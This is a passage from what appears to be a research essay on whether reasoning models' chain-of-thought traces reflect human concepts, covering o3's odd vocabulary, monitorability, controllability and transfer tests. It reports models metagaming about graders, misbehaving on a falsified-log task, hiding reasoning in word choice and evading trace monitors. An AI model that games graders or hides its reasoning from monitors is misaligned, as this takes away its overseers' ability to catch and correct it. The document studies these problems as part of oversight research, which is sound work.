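The table does not establish that o3's concepts are human, because reviewers can report a meaning only after they have understood it. If "illusions" sometimes stood for a category that no person has, reviewers would have recorded the passage as nonsense or settled on the nearest English sense. The meanings in the table would therefore all be human even if many of o3's other meanings were not.

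Schoen acknowledges this "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. The uses of "illusions" that make sense are the ones closest to ordinary English. Schoen adds that the word never appears with a completely unrelated meaning, such as "truck". That counts against an arbitrary code for familiar things, but it would be much harder to notice if the word stood for an unfamiliar concept.

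The checkpoint analysis has the same limitation. It classifies words by whether they refer to something inside or outside the story, which a judge can do without knowing exactly what the words mean. The share of outside references could rise whether the model is using the human concept of a grader or some stranger category that includes graders.

The passages that make no sense are not evidence of alien concepts either. Schoen guesses that o3 first repeated some of these words for no good reason and that a few of them later acquired uses. If so, many of the remaining uses are by-products with no function. Researchers could test this by having people study several hundred uses of "illusions" and then predict where the word belongs in new passages. If people failed but a small classifier trained on the model's activations succeeded, the word would have a regular use that people had not grasped.

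Some indirect evidence suggests that readers of o3's traces miss little that affects its behaviour. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites a comparison of monitorability, or how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its trace. In that comparison, o3 scored about the same as o4-mini and higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are much easier to read. But an observer can detect cheating without understanding every word, so the result only loosely limits how much meaning readers could be missing.

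### The repetitive passages and safety training

Outcome training may have contributed little to the passages that look most alien. Schoen originally blamed capability training for strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", but then read o3's traces from before safety training. "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in them, while the repetitive strings were far rarer, so Schoen concluded that safety training was largely responsible for the repetition. Schoen made this claim in online comments in 2026, including one on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, and the public evidence for it is a small set of complete traces.

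OpenAI's safety training used a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* explains that this method applies supervised fine-tuning to the reasoning trace as well as the answer, using example traces that contain safety rules and reasoning about how to apply them. This is not strict outcome-based reinforcement learning, so if Schoen is right, o3's most repetitive passages are not good examples of what rewarding only outcomes does to a model.

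It is unclear why imitating sensible reasoning would cause repetition. The example traces, which a model had written, may already have contained some of the odd words, and training on them may have made those words more likely. Schoen accepts that the comparison does not prove that fine-tuning on traces must make them less legible. Nostalgebraist agrees that the repetition probably has no function, but still finds o3's traces from before safety training much harder to read than those of any other model, including R1-Zero.

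Schoen has also said that words such as "illusions" and "marinade" became much more common during capability training. This and the claim about repetition could both be true if capability training made the words common and safety training made the model more likely to get stuck repeating them. What "watchers" and "scoreboard" referred to changed entirely before safety training, so those changes remain better evidence about capability training.

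Safety training also changed how often o3 wrote about oversight, but not in a consistent direction. These are the shares of samples that contained metagaming, according to OpenAI:

| Scenario | Late in capability training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| High score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsified log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the falsified-log scenario, the model also nearly stopped misbehaving. It may have stopped considering what a grader would reward, or only stopped writing about it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. A word's disappearance from the traces does not show that the model has lost the concept it expressed.

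### Feeding the words back to o3

Outsiders cannot edit o3's traces, so some have put the odd words into their own messages to see how it responds. One user asked for a new kind of sudoku and inserted "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions" into the request. o3 designed the puzzle without mentioning the words. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 commented on the phrase and treated it as a matter of style. The user suggested that the odd words o3 often uses might be padding that shifts its activations in some simple way but has no meaning as language.

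Another user repeated the experiment with less clear results. o3 barely reacted to the "glitch" words, mentioning only a "glitchy feel" as a goal. It might have used that phrase and ignored the other simply because "glitch" is a more natural theme for a puzzle than "disclaim". The second user then tried near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", and o3 briefly took this as a request to renounce references. Both users saw only summaries of the reasoning, which could have left out remarks about the strange words, and neither reported enough repetitions to rule out chance.

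Nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it had worked out what the phrase meant. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle, counting the letters in each word, shifting the initials along the alphabet and looking for an anagram in the initials of synonyms. Partway through, it began to produce the same words, repeated one 14-word sequence 14 times, added "(lol)" and returned to the puzzle. It never mentioned that its own reasoning contained the phrase it was trying to explain.

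Schoen argues that o3 could use these words meaningfully without being able to explain them to a user, because OpenAI's models handle text in separate channels. The user's message arrives in one, the reasoning goes in another, called "analysis", and the answer goes in a third, called "final". Training may have taught o3 to use "vantage" in a particular way only in the analysis channel. The same token in a user's message could then produce quite different activations, and o3 would interpret it as an ordinary English word. People also use many words correctly that they would struggle to define.

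Nostalgebraist replied that both kinds of text appeared in the analysis channel during the puzzle experiment, since the model copied out the phrase to study it and then lapsed into similar phrases of its own. This weakens Schoen's objection, but a model may still process a phrase differently when quoting it than when using it. Nostalgebraist was not fully convinced by the experiment either.

A fairer test would leave the words in the analysis channel. Researchers would take a trace in which o3 uses "watchers", replace the word with "graders" or an unrelated noun, and let the model continue from there. If "graders" did not change what o3 did next but the unrelated noun did, "watchers" would have the meaning that reviewers gave it. OpenAI could run this test on o3, but outsiders cannot. Outsiders could run it on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has released, but Schoen and colleagues did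 not find the odd vocabulary in that model.

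## Whether a readable trace shows that the concepts are human

Unlike o3's traces, those of most other models, including Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek's models, read more or less as ordinary language. We can conclude from this that the models think in human concepts only if a model with non-human concepts would probably write something unreadable. The parcel model is a counterexample, since it kept writing "fragile" after it had begun to sort by what breaks on the belt. The inference is weaker still if the developer trained the model to write readably.

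### Training that acts on the text

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, which helped make R1's traces more readable than R1-Zero's, measures only the proportion of words in the target language. A 100-word English trace with five Chinese words scores 0.95. Replacing those five with English words raises the score to 1, whether or not the new words mean the same thing. R1's cleaner English is therefore evidence that the training worked, but not that R1's concepts are more human than R1-Zero's.

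Rewarding models for readable traces can make a readable trace much weaker evidence of human concepts. As an invented example, suppose that with no pressure on the text, 90% of models with human concepts and 30% of models with detached concepts would write readable traces. Someone who starts at 50% and then sees a readable trace should raise the probability of human concepts to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If developers reward readability and the two shares rise to 98% and 96%, the same observation gives only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.96), or about 51%, so the trace is almost worthless as evidence even though it looks just as good.

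Developers can also make traces more informative without having anyone read them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for traces that carry information about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a trace c and an output y is the average of

log₂ [ P(y | c) / P(y) ]

Mutual information measures how much better someone can predict the output after seeing the trace. Training to increase it made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had become less informative, one of them after training against a monitor. But the measure doesn't depend on which concept a word expresses. Of the 100 parcels in the earlier example, the packers call 40 fragile, and 40 would break on the belt. Whichever group the model labels "fragile", the label fully determines the route and the mutual information is 0.97 bits, so this training would favour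 neither concept.

### What developers have disclosed

Few widely used models were clearly trained without pressure on their traces. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning and stopped with Claude 4.5. It still fine-tuned later models on traces from earlier ones, so the later models could have learned a style that Anthropic had once rewarded.

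Some of the pressure was accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident. That could be enough to matter, because if graders slightly prefer tidy reasoning and nothing in the other 92% favours untidy reasoning, the preference can accumulate. Nostalgebraist is less sure, because Anthropic had given the grader no instructions about what to do with the reasoning.

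OpenAI has disclosed similar accidents, in which some training runs graded the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, though not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

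However, OpenAI's investigation looked for damage to monitoring, whereas the concern in inferring concepts from readable text is that grading made the text look better. OpenAI's stated policy of not putting optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning of its frontier models does not settle this either, because the accidents happened under that policy and o3's safety training included fine-tuning on example traces.

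### Whether drift is the default

Bronson Schoen, the Apollo researcher who studied o3's vocabulary, is suspicious of readable traces. Schoen holds that training on outcomes alone will, by default, change what a model's words mean. If a trace reads like polished English, Schoen argues, the developer has probably influenced the text, deliberately or not. Claude's traces lack even the mild compression that a length penalty should produce, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining". Schoen also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who at first disagreed but later guessed that every Anthropic model has in effect been trained on its reasoning, through leakage from training on its answers and through traces inherited from earlier models.

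Nostalgebraist thinks o3 is the outlier. Models from at least nine other families write in much more ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3 or have probably had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero is easier to read than o3, in nostalgebraist's experience, and its illegibility score from Jozdien is only slightly higher than R1's (4.59 against 4.30), although faulty hosting contaminated the R1 figure. On this account, a model that already reasons readably when reinforcement learning begins may stay readable, because training builds on that style and nothing in particular pushes the model away from it.

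The Claude models provide a rough test. If large-scale reinforcement learning always made traces illegible unless the developer penalised illegibility, then the traces of models that Anthropic trained after it stopped supervising their reasoning should be harder to read than those of earlier models. Nostalgebraist sees no such decline. Schoen can reply that the accidents and the inherited traces kept up the pressure for legibility, and the 8% figure gives that reply some support.

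Nostalgebraist's more basic objection is that Schoen has not specified which observations would count against the view. Schoen cited illegible traces from R1 as support, and when nostalgebraist objected that R1 is normally readable, Schoen attributed that readability to DeepSeek's countermeasures. Pressure on the text also does not always make it more readable. o3's safety training, the intervention outsiders know most about, seems to have made its traces less readable, which surprised both writers.

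Schoen answers that models with undisclosed training, such as Gemini and Grok, should not count as evidence for either side. Schoen then puts the same question to the critics, arguing that if they treat o3 as the product of a poor training setup, they need another special explanation for the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex, and perhaps one for each odd model after that. Schoen also points out that nobody has shown that outcome training can run for a long time without either intervention or significant drift.

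Nostalgebraist and Schoen are partly arguing about different things. Nostalgebraist's comparison across companies is good evidence that outcome training need not produce text as strange as o3's. But Schoen's main claim is about meaning, and the meaning of words can drift while a trace still looks normal. Researchers noticed the change in "watchers" only after reading o3's traces at length, and no one has reported following ordinary words through the training of Gemini or Claude in the same way.

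A fair test would use a model with fully documented training, no curated traces and no reward on the text. Researchers would record what its common words refer to at each checkpoint. If the meanings stayed stable after long training, that would count against Schoen's view. If they drifted in a model that began with readable reasoning, that would count against the idea that a good start is enough to keep them stable.

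Some evidence suggests that whether training improves or degrades traces depends on the data. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers across several model families and training domains. Early in training, traces sometimes came to reflect the model's computation better, although this was not a goal of the training. The gains depended heavily on how diverse the training data were and whether they included instruction-following tasks, and were unrelated to gains in capability. This is evidence against the idea that outcome training always degrades traces, but it concerns early training, and drift could begin later.

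### Models that can change their style on request

A trace is also weak evidence about a model's concepts if the model can write in any style on request. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues tested this ability, which they call controllability. They used more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that comply. In an example from the conference version of the paper, the model must reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind only 5% of the time.

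OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which published the test in March 2026, reports low scores for frontier models at the time, from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. The score of a small Olmo 3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

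An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. One of the researchers behind the test hypothesized that Anthropic had put pressure on that model's reasoning, making it unusually controllable. If so, training on the trace has an effect that researchers can measure without access to the company's records.

Later OpenAI models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of them on traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, a comparison that both *Astra is hard to monitor* and Financial Express report:

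| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor because it is more capable, and denies that direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture caused the difference. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop in monitorability is too large for capability alone to explain. It mentions pretraining data that now contain many discussions of monitoring, and recurrent depth, a design in which activations pass through the same layers more than once before the model writes a token.

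A model that solves a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" presumably still uses the concept. When a model does write the word where a biologist would, it may be following a convention it could drop. However, the test measures mostly superficial features, and following an instruction to change style is different from changing it unprompted. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding monitors.

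### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Even a perfectly honest trace covers only the part of the reasoning that the model writes down. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined what makes OpenAI's models better at solving problems with no written reasoning, and what makes their traces more controllable. Some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, and so did lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

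exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and the ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace.

Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the small Olmo model, so its effect seems to depend on the model or the tasks. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

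The link with perplexity complicates the detachment view. A base model lowers its perplexity largely by predicting human text better, which should require it to draw human distinctions more finely. The same improvement lets it do more reasoning without writing it out. Its unwritten reasoning may therefore use human concepts as much as its written reasoning does, just as a person who stops writing out long division still means the same thing by division.

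The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long a mathematics problem GPT-6 Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the result at about 30 minutes, whereas its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from the model's general ability. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitors in some tests.

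Readable traces also leave out things that affect the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. Some omissions may be less serious than they look, since a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it.

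A fluent trace can mislead its reader. Exame reports that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of violations by GPT-6 Astra, and that the checking model missed 19% of the records when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. Still, the result raises a concern about studies that rely on a language model to judge whether a trace makes sense.

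Legibility is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's concepts are human. A model whose concepts have detached from human ones could still write clear English, because of its training or because most of its thinking stays in the activations. Strange writing could come from a model with human concepts because of its style, a server fault or a useless habit. The evidence is strongest on problems too hard to solve without writing. OpenAI gave Astra extra mathematics tasks to complete without being noticed, and a monitor that read both the trace and the actions detected them every time. On such tasks, the model writes down enough of its reasoning for another model to recognise its subject. But recognising stray arithmetic is much easier than noticing that a model uses "honest" in a slightly different sense.

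## Whether other models and people can use the reasoning

Another way to study a trace is a transfer test, which measures whether the trace helps another reader. The provider is the model that wrote the trace, and the receiver is another model or a person who uses it to try to solve the same problem. If a receiver that never went through the provider's reinforcement learning can still work from the trace, it probably has the concepts needed to follow the reasoning.

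The result means little without knowing what the receiver can do alone. One measure is the share of the provider's lead that the trace passes on:

share = (accuracy with trace − accuracy alone) / (provider's accuracy − accuracy alone)

If a receiver solves 20% of the problems alone and 65% with traces from a provider that solves 80%, the share is 0.75.

A high share can be misleading. In the parcel example, the model writes "fragile, so by hand", but it now uses "fragile" for parcels that would break on the belt. A packer who follows these traces routes all 100 parcels correctly without learning which ones would break. To find out whether the packer has learned the model's concept, an experimenter would have to take away the traces and give the packer new parcels. A packer who still uses the ordinary sense of "fragile" would get about 80 out of 100 right, while one who had learned the model's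 concept would get nearly all right.

### Copying an answer and continuing an argument

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to separate copying from real use of the reasoning. They gave traces from three open models to four weaker models. The problems came from the AIME mathematics competition; MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge; and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts. They cut each trace into ten segments and showed the weaker model the first segment, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

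Receivers given a complete trace scored almost as well as the providers. On AIME, the receivers solved between 16% and 46% of the problems alone, and the providers solved between 70% and 84%. With a complete trace, the receivers came within 0.17 percentage points of the providers on average. The gap was 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 points on ZebraLogic.

When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, most of their successes came from copying the answer in the trace. In 94.5% of the cases where the receiver eventually succeeded, it first gave the right answer only once the trace had stated it. When receivers could continue the reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the trace stated the answer. This figure overstates what the traces contributed, because it includes problems that a receiver could have solved without help.

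Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked at just the 494 cases where the receiver failed alone but succeeded with a partial trace in which the answer had not yet appeared. In 235 of these, the partial trace supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem into cases. In 234 it supplied intermediate results, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 they checked.

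On the other benchmarks, checking whether the trace has stated the final answer isn't always enough to show that a receiver used the reasoning. On ZebraLogic, receivers in the immediate-answer condition could have copied much of the solution, even though 40.1% of their first successes came before the trace had given all of it. They had seen 82.8% of its parts on average when they first succeeded, compared with 37.7% for receivers that could continue the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, receivers often succeeded before the trace stated the answer because they already knew something about the question.

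These results show that a weaker model can complete a stronger model's unfinished argument. They give less evidence about whether reinforcement learning changes concepts, because all four receivers were reasoning models. Two were smaller models from the same families as two of the providers, and a third had been trained on R1's outputs. If training had given these families some shared non-human concept, the traces could have transferred just as well.

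### Readers without training in reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used more suitable readers, mainly Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, two small models with no explicit training in writing out reasoning. The study covered 84,396 traces by 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test.

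The researchers cut the traces at depths from 2% to 100% and let the receiver write up to 1,024 tokens of its own. A provider's main score is the receivers' average accuracy across all these depths, so a trace that helps early scores higher than one that helps only at the end.

A trace could also score well by giving away the answer in its first line, so a further score measures how evenly the help is spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces for which the receiver first succeeds at depth x, out of |X| possible depths. The score is

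−Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|

It is 0 if the receiver always first succeeds at the same depth, and 1 if its first successes are spread equally over all depths.

Roytburg and colleagues' rankings only partly support their conclusion that the best-performing models write traces that transfer poorly. Overall, accuracy and transfer had a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate model, at 81%, and came 11th of 12 on the main transfer score. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, came first and third on transfer. Those two models came eighth and tenth on evenness.

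Cutting each trace off where the correct answer first appeared barely changed the main ranking (average correlation 0.84). Longer traces transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68. This suggests that concise traces are harder for small models to use because they leave out steps those models need.

R1 and QwQ ranked high, with QwQ in fourth place, even though both seemed to write a good deal of garbled text in Arun Jose's study. Small models that had never learned to reason at length could still make good use of their traces. However, Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer only on problems that all the providers had solved, and Jose found that traces became less legible on harder questions. The sample therefore probably contains few of the passages that people find strangest.

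The detachment view also gives little reason to expect transfer to fail on competition mathematics and law school puzzles, because human concepts already work well there. A transfer test would be more informative on a task where non-human concepts could earn more reward than human ones.

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) found that a trace often makes other models give the same answer as each other. The effect was stronger for traces that people ranked higher, and was also positively correlated with post-training by reinforcement learning. If such training normally produced a private language, that correlation should have been negative. But the measure also counts cases where a trace leads the models to the same wrong answer.

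### GPT-6 Astra's terse traces

More capable readers may be able to fill in what a short trace leaves out. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave traces from several frontier models, with the final answers removed, to readers of varying ability. Every reader could use the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with little loss. With GPT-6 Astra's much terser traces, strong readers still came close to Astra's accuracy, but some weaker ones fell well short, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano lost the most.

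Sometimes a weaker receiver gave a wrong answer even though the reasoning contained the right one. Foreign concepts do not easily explain this, since the answer to a mathematics problem is usually an ordinary number or formula. The receiver may have failed to identify which of several expressions was the answer, or may have rejected the right answer because it could not follow the argument.

A receiver's ability does not fully explain how much it gains from Astra's traces. GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solve similar numbers of these problems on their own but benefited from the traces to different degrees. The weaker receivers also did much better with the traces than without. Luo and colleagues note that the providers' traces differed in correctness, content and style as well as length, so the comparison does not prove that brevity caused the losses. They predict that writing out the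 missing steps would restore most of a terse trace's usefulness to weak receivers and make little difference to strong ones. If they are right, weak receivers already have the concepts they need for Astra's mathematics and lack only the intermediate steps.

### Human readers

Studies with people mostly measure how easy a trace is to follow, not whether its concepts are human. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of text on questions about which events happened at the same time: R1's original traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and short correct traces generated by an algorithm. They trained four small models on each kind and had 100 people rate the texts on a five-point scale, with each person seeing only one kind.

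| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of following the steps | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Training on R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, although people found those traces the hardest to follow. The algorithm's traces were the easiest for people to follow but gave weaker results as training data. Traces that help a model learn are therefore not always easy for people to follow.

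The models learned from the traces in training instead of reading them while solving a problem, so this is not a transfer test in the usual sense. The low ratings could reflect the length of R1's traces rather than unfamiliar concepts. Answering one of these questions takes only one or two facts from a passage, and R1 is known for writing at length. The summaries kept some of R1's reasoning in under 100 words, and people followed them easily.

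Interviews in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) support this explanation. People who tried to find errors in reasoning traces complained that the traces were too long, repetitive and badly organised. Several could not connect premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself or returned to an earlier line of reasoning, and one mentioned abrupt jumps between steps. All of these problems can occur in text that uses only familiar concepts.

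People may also misunderstand a trace that seems easy to follow. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested which steps of a trace depend on which by removing an earlier sentence and having the model write a later one again. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, the later step depended on the missing one. As the title indicates, people can form a wrong account of a trace from reading it, so someone who reports understanding a trace might still fail a transfer test. It is better to give people part of a trace and measure whether they can continue it, as Cheng and colleagues did with models.

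### The cost of training for legibility

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older OpenAI paper, directly measured how training for correct answers affects people's ability to check a model's work. The researchers started with a model trained on varied mathematics, including derivations written by people, then rewarded it only for correct answers to grade-school problems. Its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

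Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones before this training, but became slower and less accurate as it continued. Legibility declined even though the model started with a readable style and a small KL penalty held it near its starting point. Researchers disagree about whether a readable starting style is enough to keep traces readable, and Schoen has cited the paper as evidence against relying on one. The paper is much weaker evidence about whether the model lost human concepts, because grade-school arithmetic requires no new concepts and anyone would find a long solution harder to check in 45 seconds.

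Kirchner and colleagues then tried to preserve legibility by training two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind (soundness).

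After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was more accurate than the original model. However, it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

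Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions stayed accurate but became hard to read. Solutions that a small model could check more easily were also easier for people to check, so transfer tests can sometimes use a small model in place of a person, at least for checking school arithmetic.

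### What success and failure leave open

A trace may transfer well even if the model's concepts are not human, and badly even if they are. Most of the other explanations have a control that would help to rule them out:

| Result | Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The reader copied the answer | Cut the trace before the answer or most of its parts appear |
| Success | The reader could solve the problem anyway | Use only problems it fails alone |
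| Success | The reader learned the writer's usage from similar traces | Use a reader from before reinforcement learning, with no such traces in its training data |
| Failure | The trace left out steps | Write the missing steps out |
| Failure | The style was unfamiliar | Reword the trace |
| Failure | The reader lacked facts or ability | Supply the facts, or use a stronger reader |

Shared training data is the hardest problem. Developers train many models on the same web text and on one another's traces, so two models could both use "illusions" in a way that no person understands. If one model could use the other's reasoning, that would show that they share the usage, but not that the usage is human. Using a model checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the reader reduces this risk only if its midtraining did not include traces with the odd usage.

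A reader may also fail to follow a trace because they lack the relevant facts, even if they understand its concepts. Roytburg and colleagues had small models judge whether other models' traces were correct. For mathematics, traces that transferred better were also much easier to judge, even after adjusting for length. For science questions, this relationship disappeared after the adjustment, and the researchers suggest that the small models did not know enough science to check the claims.

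Style can affect the result too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes training small models on reasoning written by people and on versions reworded to resemble the models' own writing. The rewording raised the best accuracy of a model with 2 billion parameters from 17% to 20%. A model with 9 billion parameters did better with the reworded traces than with any other training data in the study. People wrote the original traces, so alien concepts cannot explain why those traces worked less well. The experiment tested learning from traces, not reading them, but a receiver could also do badly with an unfamiliar style simply because it has seen little text like it.

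### Rewording a trace

Researchers have used paraphrases since 2023 to test whether a trace depends on its exact wording. If a model hides information in its choice of words, a paraphrase should destroy that information. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an experiment that reworded progressively more of a trace and then let the model continue. A model that relied on a hidden code should have had trouble continuing from a partly reworded trace. Instead, the model reached its original answer more often as the reworded part grew, so a hidden code was probably not an important source of its accuracy.

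*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) comes closer to a transfer test. GPT-3.5 reworded the reasoning of GPT-4, a stronger model, on algebra word problems. The reworded versions kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 answering from scratch. Both experiments predate large-scale outcome training of reasoning models, so they provide a method and a baseline, but no evidence about models like o3.

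*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers requiring that current models perform and behave much the same when a paraphraser rewords each part of their reasoning. Rewording can moderately reduce a model's performance if the model has not been trained to cope with it. The paper cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos as a sign that current models can tolerate some kinds of paraphrase after such training. It also warns that even very strong paraphrasing cannot guarantee that a model never hides its reasoning.

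A paraphrase test can wrongly suggest that a model has lost human concepts or that it has kept them. If o3 uses "overshadow" to mean "override", a paraphraser that doesn't know this might write "cast a shadow over", and the next step would fail even though "override" is an ordinary human concept. With the parcel model, a paraphraser could change "fragile, so by hand" to "breakable, so carry it", and the parcel would still go the right way, although the model's category matches neither word.

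### Translating a drifted trace back

A translator that has studied how a model uses its words could avoid the mistake with "overshadow". Schoen has suggested training a model to put drifted traces into a clear order and undo the changes in meaning. If o3's traces from before its safety training resemble hurried personal notes, as Schoen thinks, a translator should be able to learn the shorthand from enough examples.

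Kim and Lee built something similar for solutions that had not drifted in this way. To avoid the legibility tax, they first trained a model to solve grade-school problems without any pressure to be clear. They then kept that solver fixed and trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a smaller verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable reached only 22.3%. On a separate test set, the translation gave the same answer as the original 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee thought the translations looked clearer but did not test them on people.

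For this question, the method's weakness is that it counts a translation as faithful whenever its final answer matches the solver's. The translator could ignore the solver's reasoning and write its own argument for the same answer, and it might well manage this on a grade-school problem.

A better experiment would start with a model that has had no midtraining on machine-written traces. Researchers would train one copy with outcome reward alone until its traces became hard to follow, and keep a frozen copy to read them. They would select problems that the trained copy solves and the frozen copy does not, and remove the final answer from every trace. Because both copies start from the same weights, any difference between them must come from the later training.

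A third copy would be trained as the translator. It would receive the writer's trace with the answer removed. It would be rewarded when the frozen reader, using only the translation, reached the writer's answer. The training problems should include some that the writer gets wrong. If the reader then makes the same unusual mistake, the translation has probably conveyed the writer's reasoning instead of replacing it with a correct solution. A paraphraser should reword each translation before the reader receives it, so that the translator cannot pass on answers in a private code.

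Suppose that the writer solves 80% of the test problems and that the frozen reader, with several attempts at each, gets 10% right alone. These invented results show how the experiment could distinguish the explanations:

| What the reader receives | Only the notation changed | The trace also omits steps | The reader lacks the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Translation of the words only | 75% | 40% | 35% |
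| Translation with omitted steps written out | 75% | 75% | 40% |

The original trace gives the same result in every column, so an ordinary transfer test can't settle the question. A poor translator could also produce the result in the last column. To check for this, researchers could give the writer some training on plain text, then give it the translation in place of the original passage. If the writer could continue successfully but the frozen reader could not, the translation would have preserved something that only the writer could use. Researchers could also change a number in the original trace and see whether the translation changed with it, since a translator that was solving the problems itself might produce the same translation anyway.

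The frozen reader is still a language model, so people would have to take the test as well. They would study translated traces with unfamiliar terms explained, much as chess grandmasters have studied ideas taken from a chess program. They would then sort new cases without the model's help. If people could learn a concept this way that the frozen reader lacked, the concept would be new but still human-anchored.

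## What systems trained without human examples learned: chess and invented languages

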